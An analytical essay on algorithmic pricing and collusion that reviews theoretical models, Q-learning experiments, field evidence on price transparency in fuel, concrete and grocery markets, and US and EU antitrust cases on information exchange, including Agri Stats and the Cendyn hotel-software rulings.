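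Harrington seems right that a ban on pooling data would not be enough, since a vendor could still aim for joint profit using public data. But pooled data still matters, because a vendor with that aim can raise joint profit further if it knows more, and it can choose how much of that knowledge to pass on.

### Revealing slumps and hiding booms

In one of his models, Harrington assumes that clients commit to following the vendor's advice. Sugaya and Wolitzky drop that assumption in their January 2026 paper. Their intermediary observes demand and aims to maximize its clients' combined profits, but it controls only what it tells them, and any client can undercut the others.

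This example again uses two sellers of identical products who face demand of 10 in a boom and 6 in a slump, with a discount factor of 0.55. Undercutting doubles a seller's profit for one period, but the seller then loses its half of the profit in every later period. At this discount factor, that loss is worth 1.22 times one period's share. The table compares the gain and the loss when sellers charge the monopoly price for the demand they expect.

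| What the sellers know | Demand they expect | Price | Gain from undercutting | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a boom | 10 | 5.00 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Nothing about demand | 8 | 4.00 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| The intermediary has not reported a slump | 8.98 | 4.49 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Sellers who know there is a boom will undercut a price of 5. Sellers who don't know whether demand is high or low will keep to a price of 4, but that is too high in slumps and too low in booms to maximize their profits. By the formulas in Wang and Ye, the intermediary does best by truthfully reporting about 66% of slumps and sending the same "high demand" message in every other period, boom or slump. Sellers who receive that message put the chance of a boom at 74%, which leaves just enough doubt to stop them undercutting a price of 4.49.

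Their joint profit then averages 16.5 per period, compared with 16 when they know nothing about demand and 11.6 when they always know it. Buyers do much worse than under full disclosure. They pay 4.49 in every boom instead of about 1.7, and they also pay 4.49 in a third of slumps, when the monopoly price is 3.

With many possible levels of demand, the rule becomes a cutoff. The intermediary reveals the exact level when demand is below the cutoff and otherwise says only that demand is high. Prices then vary with demand below the cutoff and stay fixed above it. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that when the monopoly price rises with demand, this selective disclosure leads to prices at least as high as full disclosure does at every level of demand. When products differ and demand is linear, however, the intermediary generally reveals the very highest levels too and hides those in the middle. Apartments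 differ a lot, so the cutoff rule may not apply to rental markets.

There is little evidence that RealPage did anything like this. It withheld detailed data from clients even when they asked for it, but its stated reason was the risk of an antitrust case. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that it meant to reduce the temptation to undercut. They also point out that users charged sharply lower rents in the recession and modestly higher rents afterwards. This pattern fits the theory, but faster responses to demand would explain it equally well.

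### Q-learners with and without demand data

Wang and Ye tested the theory in July 2026 with Q-learning programs in the same market. Demand was either 6 or 10, and there were 11 possible prices. Some pairs of programs received no information about demand, some were always told its level, and some received the selective reports, with slumps reported truthfully between 10% and 90% of the time. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and varied the discount factor from 0.50 to 0.99.

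In theory, impatient sellers earn less when they always know demand than when they know nothing about it, while sellers with a discount factor above about 0.59 earn more. The programs showed the opposite pattern, as impatient ones earned more with full disclosure and patient ones earned more with none. The same reversal appeared in a market with logit demand. Selective reports led to higher profits than full disclosure at every discount factor, as the theory predicts, but only when the researchers picked the most profitable of the nine reporting rates for each discount factor.

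The size of the tables may explain part of the reversal. A program without demand data had 1,331 entries to learn, while a fully informed one, which tracked demand in both the current and the previous period, had 5,324 and the same exploration schedule. Knowing demand can raise joint profit only from 16 to 17 even for perfectly patient colluders, so slightly worse learning could cancel that gain. Table size would not explain why the data helped impatient programs.

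Wang and Ye conclude that limits on information sharing may backfire, and they mention US proposals to restrict the use of competitors' non-public data. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it varied only what the pricing programs knew about demand. In every treatment, each program saw both sellers' prices from the previous period, so it could always detect a price cut. The result is a reason for caution about banning shared demand forecasts, but it does not show that hiding competitors' rents from a pricing program would raise prices. RealPage's pooled data contained both demand information and competitors' rents.

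It also matters whether all sellers have the same data. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, let both pricing programs, one or neither see current demand in this market. Both programs again saw past prices. The table shows each seller's profit per period under the most common pricing pattern. Full collusion would earn each seller 8.50.

| Who saw demand | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
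|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| Only one | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Neither | 7.02 | 3.63 |

Patient programs usually settled on one price for both booms and slumps, so it made little difference which programs were informed. At the lower discount factor, two informed programs most often charged about 2.1 in slumps and 1.05 in booms. This resembles the price wars during booms that Rotemberg and Saloner predicted. The pattern did not hold when only one program was informed. Ye's explanation is that the uninformed program treated the other's lower boom price as undercutting and retaliated, until both charged low prices all the time.

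Both sellers lost from this, including the one with better data. Keppo and colleagues also found lower prices when two language models had unequal information, but in their study one seller could not see its rival's prices. Here the uninformed seller saw every price but misread the reason for it. A vendor that sells demand data to only some competitors could therefore set off price wars. Supplying the data to all of them removes the misunderstanding.

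## What happened when real markets published prices

RealPage's clients pool their data in private. Governments, by contrast, have often made sellers' prices public, expecting buyers to shop around and push prices down. Because these disclosure rules took effect on known dates, economists can compare prices before and after, and sometimes compare places where a rule applied with places where it did not yet apply. Most of the sellers were people, but they faced the same trade-off as a pricing program. A visible price cut wins more customers, but rivals also notice it sooner.

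### Danish concrete

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete used to post rigid list prices but give each builder a confidential discount, often of a quarter or more. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to publish the prices individual firms actually charged. Danish competition law then aimed for "the largest possible transparency", and the Council expected builders to use the figures to find better deals.

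Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, tracked the prices of two grades of concrete at 18 plants in three regions. Within a year of the first price publication, prices rose by 15% to 20%, while general inflation was 1% to 2%.

The rise was sharpest around Aarhus. The Council released January's invoice prices on 8 April 1994 and April's on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at the four plants serving the city rose by 20% to 25%. Early on, the plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but by the end of the data they differed by only 2% to 4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

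Stigler's theory of secret price-cutting predicts this. A delay of about three months, very slow by the standards of pricing software, was evidently short enough to discourage discounts. The Council also took its figures from invoices, which gave the producers reliable information they could hardly have gathered themselves, since a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association.

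The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The Council refused to share its earlier price data, and the economists knew of no figures for regions where it did not publish. Instead, they looked for other causes of the price rise and found little. Cement became cheaper, wages barely moved, and the industry had plenty of spare capacity. But a recession in construction had ended in the summer of 1993. If the low prices of January 1994 came at the end of a price war like those Green and Porter described, some of the rise might have happened without publication.

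The regional differences make publication the more likely cause. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants it covered were too far apart to compete closely. However, the Aarhus region accounts for about 70% of the national index, so the national figure mostly reflects prices there. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996. It acknowledged that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had gone up.

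### Chilean petrol

Chile introduced its rule in stages, which allows a better comparison. From March 2012, petrol stations around Santiago had to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The rule was extended to other regions month by month until July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations in cities where the rule already applied with stations in cities where it did not yet apply. Margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale price plus tax, rose by about 6.5 pesos a litre, or 9%. All four large brands raised them by similar amounts.

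The change in margins varied with local income, from a rise of around 12% in the areas with the lowest incomes to a fall of about 4% in those with the highest. Luco attributes this to drivers in richer areas looking up prices more often, which made price cuts more rewarding. He supports this with phone app records of where people were when they searched. Margins rose with the number of searches near a station up to a point, then fell.

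The app data only weakly support the second half of that pattern. According to the published coefficients, margins start to fall only where searches per head are more than five standard deviations above average, which must be true of very few stations. The records also don't distinguish drivers' searches from those of station managers checking on rivals, and managers' searches could be one reason margins rose with searches at first.

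The 9% figure is better supported, although the comparison behind it was short. Every region had joined within five months, leaving no stations to compare with, and the data contain only four groups of regions. Luco used a statistical method designed for so few groups, and the estimate was still significant at the 5% level. When he dropped the data after August 2012, the estimate was slightly smaller and significant only at the 10% level.

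Many drivers had little reason to use the website. Luco estimates that a driver who always filled up at the cheapest station in the area, instead of picking one at random, would have saved $8 to $38 a year. The average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013.

### Israeli supermarkets

In Israel, the same kind of rule lowered prices. The government required supermarket chains to post online the price of every item in their shops. Ater and Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, found that prices fell significantly and differed less from shop to shop. In a 2019 version of the study, they found that prices fell 4% to 5% relative to several comparison groups, mainly in the expensive chains. According to Luco's summary of their work, the price differences shrank quickly, but overall prices fell only after several months.

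Ater and Rigbi report that shoppers rarely visited the price-comparison websites, so the fall in prices did not come from shoppers studying the data themselves. Journalists used the data to run large price surveys, and the cheapest chains quoted those surveys in their advertisements. Shoppers are more likely to believe a shop's claim to be cheap when a newspaper has checked it. A few journalists therefore informed far more shoppers than the websites did. Prices fell less where shoppers had probably compared them already. Ater and Rigbi give popular products and heavy-discount chains as examples.

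Prices fell on average, but some shoppers may have ended up paying more. After the rule took effect, chains began charging the same price in all their shops, which could have raised prices at branches that had faced strong competition. The benefit also seems to depend on newspapers continuing to run the surveys, which no disclosure rule can guarantee.

Italy gave buyers information even more directly, with motorway signs that showed fuel prices at nearby stations, so drivers did not have to look them up. Luco cites a study by Rossi and Chintagunta in which average margins fell by 20% after the signs went up.

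### The German fuel database

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change almost immediately to a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. Websites, phone apps and car navigation systems show the prices to drivers. The authorities set up this system because they were worried about high prices and tacit collusion.

The rule covered the whole country at once, so a comparison group has to come from abroad, where fuel taxes and local shocks differ. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the evidence on the rule's effects as conflicting. In the more favourable estimates, petrol and diesel prices fell by a lasting 1% to 2%. At the average petrol price from 2016 to 2018, €1.36 a litre, that is 1.4 to 2.7 cents, which is large compared with a station's average margin of 8.3 cents.

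Shell then used visible prices in a way that probably hurt drivers. In 2015 it promised holders of its loyalty card the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, updated within 30 minutes. Assad and colleagues cite two studies in which average petrol prices rose soon afterwards. A rival that cut its price could expect Shell to match the cut for cardholders, so the cut would attract fewer of them.

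### Pricing software at German stations

The public database had been running for almost four years by 2017, when trade magazines were advertising machine-learning pricing software to German stations. Assad and colleagues wanted to know how the software affected margins, but neither the stations nor the vendors disclosed who used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour.

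For each station, the researchers looked for the week when each of three pricing habits changed most sharply: how often the station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. That gave 3,323 adopters among about 16,000 stations, with over half of the breaks in the spring and summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the final version replaced the size of price changes with responses to crude oil prices and local weather, and again classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

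Well-run stations might be more likely both to buy software and to earn high margins. To avoid attributing the effects of good management to the software, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations of its brand that had adopted. A brand's head office presumably chooses software for reasons that have little to do with any one station.

In the 2021 version, adoption raised the average margin by about 9%, but stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In postcodes with exactly two stations, margins rose by 38% when both adopted and did not rise when only one did. The estimates changed between versions. Assad and colleagues estimated a 28% increase for two adopters in 2020. The final figure is almost 40%, but it also includes markets with three stations. The estimated average effect of adoption rose from 9% to about 15%. In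 the published paper, Assad and colleagues still find that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

The theory of detection may explain this. If only one station uses software, it can undercut the other and keep the extra customers until the other station's manager reacts. If both use software, each responds quickly to the other's price cuts, so cutting gains little. After both stations had adopted software, each became more likely to respond to a price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

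But speed alone can't explain much of this. After a break in response time, stations reacted to a rival in 54 minutes on average, down from 64. Reacting ten minutes sooner would barely change the gain from undercutting. The reliability of the response probably matters more than its speed.

Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which Assad and colleagues take as a sign that the programs learned to collude. Stations averaged nine price changes a day after an abrupt change in how often they repriced. That is about 3,300 changes a year, while the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods at mid-range settings. If the German programs did learn, they must have learned more efficiently. Vendors say they first train their software on past data, but that makes the long delay harder to explain. Managers could have caused the same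 delay by gradually changing the settings, but one vendor says 80% to 90% of owners leave them alone.

The biggest doubt is whether the stations classified as adopters were actually using pricing software. The software company a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, even though a trade magazine had advertised its product there. The result for pairs of adopters also depends on only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets. A brand's change in pricing policy in 2017, made for some other reason, could have caused both the breaks and the higher margins. But such a change should also have raised margins at stations without local rivals.

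Every station could see its rivals' prices throughout, so the study shows what may happen when pricing software enters an already transparent market. It does not test the effect of transparency itself. Few other field studies exist. In a 2026 post on *AI and collusion*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites only this study and Musolff's 2025 study of online sellers as real-world evidence for concern.

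### Learning to coordinate in Perth

Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, must report their prices to the authorities a day in advance. According to Luco, they took twelve years to learn to use this rule to coordinate like an effective cartel. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) traces the shift itself, which lasted about three years. The dominant firms led price increases and experimented with prices until the market had focal points, which are patterns that each firm expected the others to follow. Competition softened and margins grew.

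The publication rule cannot explain when coordination began, because it had already been in force for years. It did let the leading firms see who had followed them. Comparing prices one year before and one year after the rule took effect would have missed the harm. Most estimates from other countries cover only a few years, so they could miss similar delayed effects.

### A chain leaves the information service

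In Melbourne, a company called Informed Sources collected prices from the five largest petrol chains every 15 or 30 minutes and gave each chain the others' prices, station by station. Drivers could not see this data. In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) brought a case against the company and the chains. The ACCC alleged that a chain could use the service to propose a price increase, watch the response, and withdraw the increase or punish the others if they did not follow.

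The parties settled in December 2015. Informed Sources agreed to sell its data to outsiders, including makers of price-comparison apps, on reasonable commercial terms. Coles, which ran 22% of the Melbourne stations in the company's data, agreed to leave the service when its contract expired in April 2016. The ACCC called this "an extremely positive step" for competition.

Neither measure worked as the ACCC had hoped. No new app used the data to enter the market. Informed Sources sent people to read the prices at about three-quarters of Coles's stations every day. The other four chains could therefore still track Coles's prices, while Coles almost certainly knew less about theirs.

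*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) used daily prices from May 2015 to the end of 2017 to measure what happened next. Coles's margin rose by 5.9 cents a litre and its rivals' margins by 3.4 cents, increases of roughly 50%. Coles lost a third of its market share, but its daily profit still grew by an estimated 4%. Its rivals' profits grew by 38% to 77%. The paper also reports that the rivals' market shares grew by 45% on average, far more than customers leaving Coles could explain if sales were roughly proportional to the number of stations.

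Byrne and colleagues argue that Coles gained from being unable to see its rivals' price changes. A chain without this information cannot react quickly, so it is in effect committed to whatever price it sets. Its rivals know this, so when Coles sets a high price, they do best by raising theirs to a little below it. Coles can therefore charge more without fearing that they will stay at the old price.

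The same reasoning gives these results for the standard test market if the seller without data sets its price first and the other seller responds.

| | Price | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers, equally informed and competing | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| Seller without data | 1.64 | 0.237 |
| Seller with data | 1.54 | 0.294 |

As in Melbourne, both sellers gain, and the one with better data gains much more.

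These figures also help reconcile the rise in Melbourne with the language-model experiments of Keppo and colleagues, where hiding prices from one seller lowered the average price from 1.80 to 1.58. That final price is almost exactly the average of 1.64 and 1.54, which is 1.59. Moving to that level would be a fall for sellers who had been close to the monopoly price and a rise for sellers who had been competing. If this explains the difference, Melbourne's chains were competing harder before 2016 than the ACCC believed. However, Byrne and colleagues show that some models of collusion also predict a rise.

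The main weakness of the Melbourne study is that it has no comparison city unaffected by the change, since the researchers use Sydney only to check whether the same thing happened there when Coles left. They found no large shock to costs, demand or ownership at the time, but they cannot rule out every other cause. Two of the researchers had worked on the case for the ACCC, and one had worked on it for 7-Eleven, another of the five chains.

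Pricing software could create the same imbalance even when sellers have equal access to data, because a slow program is committed to its price between updates. Byrne and colleagues cite Brown and MacKay, who found that online sellers' algorithms update at different speeds and showed in theory that this raises prices.

### Who learned something new

Publishing prices changes a market only if people learn something from them and act on it. Danish concrete producers learned their rivals' discounts for the first time, and nothing suggests that builders made much use of the figures. Israeli supermarket chains could already have sent someone to check prices in a rival's store. The new data mostly helped journalists, who could now easily compare huge numbers of prices, and, through their reporting, shoppers.

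Petrol falls between the two. Stations usually display their prices at the roadside, so a website saves both managers and drivers a trip. That may be why the results differ so much between Chile, Germany and Italy. In Alberta's electricity market, sellers could act on companies' published offers within hours, while households could do little with them. The regulator later ended publication of the offers.

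This account is plausible, but economists developed it after seeing the results, and they have rarely measured who used the data. Luco's app records come closest to doing so, but they show a benefit from buyers' searches only at the extreme end. Nobody has yet tested the account by using it to predict the effect of a new disclosure rule.

Pricing software probably shifts the benefit of published prices towards sellers, because a program can read every price all day and few drivers will. In German markets where both stations adopted software, the average price rose by about 4 cents a litre. Even in the favourable estimates, the public database lowered prices by only 1.4 to 2.7 cents.

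### Britain's Fuel Finder

The United Kingdom has had a similar scheme, called Fuel Finder, since February 2026. Petrol stations must report price changes to it within 30 minutes, and it makes the data available to apps and websites. The CMA recommended an open-data scheme of this kind in 2023, after finding that competition between fuel retailers had weakened.

In its March 2026 post, the CMA warned that predictable algorithms could follow price leaders and punish price cuts without any communication between firms. It added that it may be able to use market investigations to deal with coordination without establishing whether the firms' understanding was tacit or explicit. The post does not discuss Fuel Finder, although the scheme supplies the sort of data such algorithms need.

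Large British chains could already watch nearby rivals' roadside signs, so the scheme may give drivers more new information than it gives the chains. If drivers or their navigation systems use it heavily, prices could fall as they did on Italian motorways. If they do not, the outcome could be worse, as it was in Chile. An early fall in prices would not rule out coordination later, since Perth's petrol stations took years to learn how to coordinate.

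## Antitrust cases on competitors exchanging information

A British petrol station can legally read its rivals' prices on Fuel Finder. But if stations privately sent each other the prices they planned to charge next week, a court could punish them even if none had promised to charge a particular price. Courts in the United States and Europe have distinguished harmful exchanges from harmless ones for a century, mostly in cases about trade-association reports, meetings and telephone calls. US courts are now applying the resulting rules to pricing software.

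Most of the American cases rest on Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An exchange of information can be evidence that competitors agreed on prices. Such an agreement is illegal *per se*, meaning that the court does not ask whether it did any harm. The agreement to share data can also be an offence in itself, in which case the court applies the *rule of reason* and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. European Union law similarly separates restrictions "by object", which are harmful by nature, from restrictions "by effect", where the authority must show the harm.

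### Lumber, boxes and salaries

In *American Column and Lumber* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down an information exchange among 365 hardwood producers with about a third of national output. Members sent their trade association daily sales reports, invoices, stock figures and price lists. Each week the association sent back a list of individual sales, with prices and buyers' names. Its statistician also forecast the market and urged members not to overproduce. The Court reasoned that real competitors do not report the smallest details of their business to each other. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Sherman Act does not require firms to compete blindly.

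Four years later the makers of maple flooring won a similar case, although there were only 22 of them and they had about 70% of the market. Their association circulated average costs, freight rates and summaries of past sales that did not identify individual firms, and it gave its statistics to the government and the trade press. After *Maple Flooring* (1925), the use of averages, past transactions and publicity was therefore a sign of a lawful exchange. The Court looked at what the firms did with their data. The 365 lumber producers had used theirs to discourage production, so they lost, even though collusion is far harder among 365 firms than among 22.

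Market structure became important in *Container Corporation* (1969). Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes supplied about 90% of the market in the south-eastern states. They had no reporting scheme, but firms asked rivals what they had last charged or quoted particular customers, and expected to provide the same information in return. The Court found a violation even though prices were falling and new firms were entering. It reasoned that in a market with few important sellers and a standard product, firms that learned a rival's price tended to match it, which kept prices from falling further. This is close to Stigler's argument about secret discounts.

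*United States Gypsum* (1978) involved an even more concentrated industry, in which eight plasterboard makers had about 94% of sales. They telephoned each other to check whether a customer had the lower offer it claimed. The companies said they needed to check because a law against price discrimination let them give selective discounts only to match a competitor. The Court did not accept this as a general excuse. But it upheld a decision overturning their criminal convictions, because the trial judge had let the jury presume intent from the effect on prices. It also said that exchanging prices is not illegal *per se*. Courts have to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and exchanges of current prices have the greatest potential to harm competition.

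*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) extended this approach to data that passes through a consultant. According to the employee who sued them, fourteen oil companies employed 80% to 90% of the industry's managerial, professional and technical staff and shared current salaries and plans for future ones. The consultant returned averages, but a company could ask for figures based on as few as three competitors. The companies also met to discuss the results, which employees could not see. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead even though the employee did not allege an agreement on salaries. An exchange could be unlawful by itself, and the use of averages was no longer a reliable defence.

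### Sales figures and future plans in Europe

European courts asked similar questions, and in one early case they condemned an exchange that contained no prices. Eight tractor suppliers with nearly 90% of the UK market received each other's sales by model and small local area, taken from official registration forms. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban on this system in 1998. In such a concentrated market, a supplier could see at once when a rival was gaining customers in a district and respond. The European Commission had treated individual suppliers' figures as harmless once they were more than a year old.

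The Court was more lenient in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), which concerned a Spanish register that showed lenders their customers' debts and defaults but not each other's plans. The Court said that such a register would not normally restrict competition if the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal which lender had supplied the data, and all lenders could use it on equal terms.

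EU competition law treats exchanges of information about future conduct much more strictly. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five mobile operators had met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the commission they paid to dealers. The Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for an infringement, and that the information need not concern prices to consumers. The Court presumes that a firm that stays in the market after learning a rival's plans takes them into account, unless the firm proves otherwise.

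The 2024 ruling on Portuguese banks applied this to an exchange that was not part of a wider cartel. Portugal's competition authority had fined 14 banks €225 million in total for sharing planned loan terms and monthly lending volumes between 2002 and 2013. The Court held that sharing intentions about future credit margins could be a restriction by object, so the authority would not have to prove that customers paid more. A Lisbon appeal court ruled in 2025 that the time limit for the fines had expired.

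The table sets out the factors that emerge from these cases. No single one decides a case.

| Factor | Safer | Riskier | Cases in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Old enough to be history | Current, or a few days old | Tractors, *Gypsum* |
| Past or future | Completed sales | Planned prices, pay or output | *Maple Flooring*, *T-Mobile*, Portuguese banks |
| Detail | Averages that hide each firm | Figures for one firm, customer or district | *American Column*, *Container*, tractors |
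| Public availability | Anyone can obtain the data | Only participants can | *Maple Flooring*, *Todd* |
| Access for buyers or workers | They see what the firms see | They see nothing | *Todd* |
| Market concentration | Many firms, varied products | Few firms, similar products | *Container*, *Gypsum*, *Asnef-Equifax* |

Some of these factors fit the economic evidence better than others. Making data public does little to prevent collusion if only sellers use it, as apparently happened with Danish concrete prices. Averages and totals can also help a cartel, as the graphite producers' shared calculator did. There is stronger evidence for considering how detailed the data is and how concentrated the market is, because both affect whether a seller can tell who has cut a price.

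### Agri Stats

The US government's case against Agri Stats, an Indiana data company, involved nearly every risky feature in the table. The Justice Department sued the company in September 2023, and six states joined the suit. *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc.* (Federal Register, 2026) contains their complaint and the government's explanation of the settlement.

Agri Stats collected data on costs, output and individual sales directly from the accounts of large chicken, pork and turkey processors. It audited the figures, so no processor could hide a discount, and sorted the meat into narrow product groups, some with only two participating sellers. Weekly reports showed each processor how its price for a product compared with the national average, where it ranked, and how much more it would earn by charging the average. An executive at the pork producer Smithfield summed up Agri Stats'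 advice as "Just raise your price." The data was 6 to 13 days old, and Agri Stats would not sell the reports to supermarkets, restaurants or farmers.

The government's expert, the economist Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price when Agri Stats reports showed it was low as to cut one when the reports showed it was high. A processor that learns it charges less than its rivals could instead keep its price and try to win more customers. Rysman also measured how prices changed when reporting started or stopped. Pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after processors left the service. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% when Agri Stats began to report them and fell by about 8.6% when it stopped.

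The bacon figures are the most persuasive, since prices moved in opposite directions when the reports began and ended. The pork and turkey estimates are harder to interpret. Agri Stats paused those reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits, and the lawsuits themselves may have frightened processors into competing. The pandemic then disrupted meat markets within months. Rysman adjusted for other influences on prices, but the figures given as "up to" are the largest estimates.

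Agri Stats replied that its reports resembled ordinary benchmarking studies and did not reveal actual prices or production volumes, and that there was no evidence of price rises across the market. The judge refused to decide the case in its favour without a trial. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), the trial due in early May would have been the first in decades in which federal antitrust enforcers focused on information exchange. The company's president, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said its data had made the chicken industry more efficient.

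The parties filed a proposed settlement on 7 May 2026 instead. On 18 May the court ordered Agri Stats to follow the settlement's terms while the final judgment awaited approval, and in June the government opened a 60-day public comment period. *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (Neeley, 2026) reports that Agri Stats also settled private cases over chicken, pork and turkey. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August chicken consumers asked a court for final approval of their own settlement with the company.

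The government's settlement with Agri Stats sets numerical limits for factors that the courts had left loose. It bans the sales reports. With a few exceptions, the remaining reports may give only industry averages or averages for each quarter of the industry, and the data must be at least 45 days old on average. February's figures, for example, may not appear before 1 April. Agri Stats must also sell most reports to anyone who wants them, and may not reveal who took part.

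The 45-day delay probably matters least, because patient sellers in the standard test market could sustain the monopoly price even if a price cut stayed hidden for years. Removing company-level figures should help more, although the limits on averages are loose. In reports that cover at least half of a market segment, an average needs data from only three processors, and one of them may supply 70% of it. If the other two supply 20% and 10%, the processor with 20% can subtract its own figures, and its largest rival then accounts for seven-eighths of the remainder. It would have to guess which firms took part, but that may not be hard in an industry with few large firms.

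### The same software in two hotel cases

Agri Stats sent competitors' figures back to its clients. But pricing software may return only a recommended price, so a client can benefit from a rival's data without seeing it. Two federal appeals courts have considered this arrangement in cases about hotels that all used software from Cendyn.

The first ruling came from the Ninth Circuit in August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, which FindLaw reprints. Guests on the Las Vegas Strip had sued Cendyn and several hotels, which had adopted its software one by one from 2004 onwards. The guests first claimed that the hotels had formed a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, each client is a spoke, and an agreement among the clients forms the rim. A trial judge found no plausible agreement among the hotels. On appeal, the guests dropped that claim and argued instead that the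 separate software licences, taken together, restrained trade.

The court disagreed and upheld the dismissal. The licences required hotels to pay for software and did not stop them from undercutting each other. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what their guests like. The hotels may all raise prices as a result, but each still wants to take the others' customers. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. In a footnote, the judges wrote that the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared such data among its clients.

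The guests in Atlantic City alleged that Cendyn's Rainmaker software continuously collected current, non-public prices and occupancy from each casino-hotel, combined them with the same data from that hotel's competitors, and recommended rates several times a day. According to their complaint, the rates went automatically into the hotels' own systems, and the hotels accepted them about 90% of the time. Only staff with special permission could override a rate, supposedly in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so.

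A New Jersey judge dismissed *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* in 2024, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision on 29 July 2026. At the dismissal stage, a court assumes the factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make an illegal agreement plausible, so the opinion does not establish how the software works.

The judges began with parallel conduct, meaning that the hotels behaved alike. All of them relied on the software throughout the period, and most raised prices while their occupancy fell. From 2017 to 2019, occupancy across the hotels fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 at prices 25% higher. Because competitors often act alike for independent reasons, the guests also needed "plus factors" that pointed to an agreement. The court accepted three:

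1. **A motive.** The casinos had years of losses to recover, in a market with few competitors and high barriers to entry.
2. **Conduct against each hotel's own interest.** An empty room costs a casino-hotel a gambler as well as a guest, so a hotel with falling occupancy would normally cut its rates.
3. **Signs of a common plan.** Each hotel allegedly knew that the others' private data shaped its own recommendations, and that the others knew this too. A Cendyn executive had also urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

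The Third Circuit acknowledged that the first two factors often show only that a few large firms watch each other closely. But it gave the second factor unusual weight because of the link between rooms and gambling, and wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" for the hotels' prices. That seems too strong, since general US inflation accounts for more than half of the 25% price rise between 2019 and 2022. A footnote in the court's opinion also shows that gambling fell from about 72% of the casinos' revenue in 2017 to 55% in 2019. A hotel has less reason to fill its rooms cheaply if each guest brings in less from gambling.

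The more important allegation was that Cendyn pooled the hotels' information. The trial judge had faulted the guests for not showing this, but the appeals judges found that the complaint did allege it. They thought it unreasonable to demand more detail about proprietary software before the guests could obtain documents from its maker. They also rejected the defence that hotels could refuse a recommendation, because competitors can fix prices without always keeping to them. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that supported the casinos, had asked whether shops that used the same spreadsheet formulas would also be conspirators. The court answered that such shops would not be pooling their confidential data in one program that set prices for most of the market.

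### Whether the two rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about whether the Atlantic City decision creates a split between the two courts. Alston & Bird (2026) say it does. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, call it arguably a split, while Arnold & Porter (2026) argue in *Leaving Las Vegas* that the rulings are largely reconcilable.

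Arnold & Porter seem right that the appeals courts have not split. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had plausibly agreed among themselves, because the guests had dropped that claim. It said that an agreement to follow Cendyn's prices would be illegal, and left open how it would rule on shared confidential data. The Atlantic City judges disagreed only with reasoning that the Nevada trial judge had used.

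The two courts read similar facts differently, and another court could find support for either reading. In Las Vegas, the Ninth Circuit thought that hotels might accept most recommendations because they trusted them or found it convenient. In Atlantic City, a 90% acceptance rate supported an inference of agreement. The Las Vegas guests also complained that hotels had stopped trying to fill their rooms and started charging more for them. The Ninth Circuit saw nothing suspicious in a firm trying to maximise its profit, but the Atlantic City judges treated much the same change as evidence of collusion.

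The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case on 20 April 2026. The Atlantic City case has gone back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence for their claims. Goerlich and colleagues expected the casinos to ask the Supreme Court for review, but noted that the Court usually prefers cases with fully developed facts and may wait for more appeals courts to rule. Trial courts have also reached different results. Arnold & Porter report that judges allowed claims over rental software from RealPage and Yardi to proceed, while an Illinois judge dismissed a case against the travel-technology company Amadeus in March 2026.

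The outcome of the Atlantic City case may depend on whether Rainmaker pools hotels' private data. The Las Vegas guests, who sued over the same vendor's products, never alleged pooling. If the software bases its advice only on a hotel's own records and public prices, the Atlantic City guests will lose their best evidence of a common plan.
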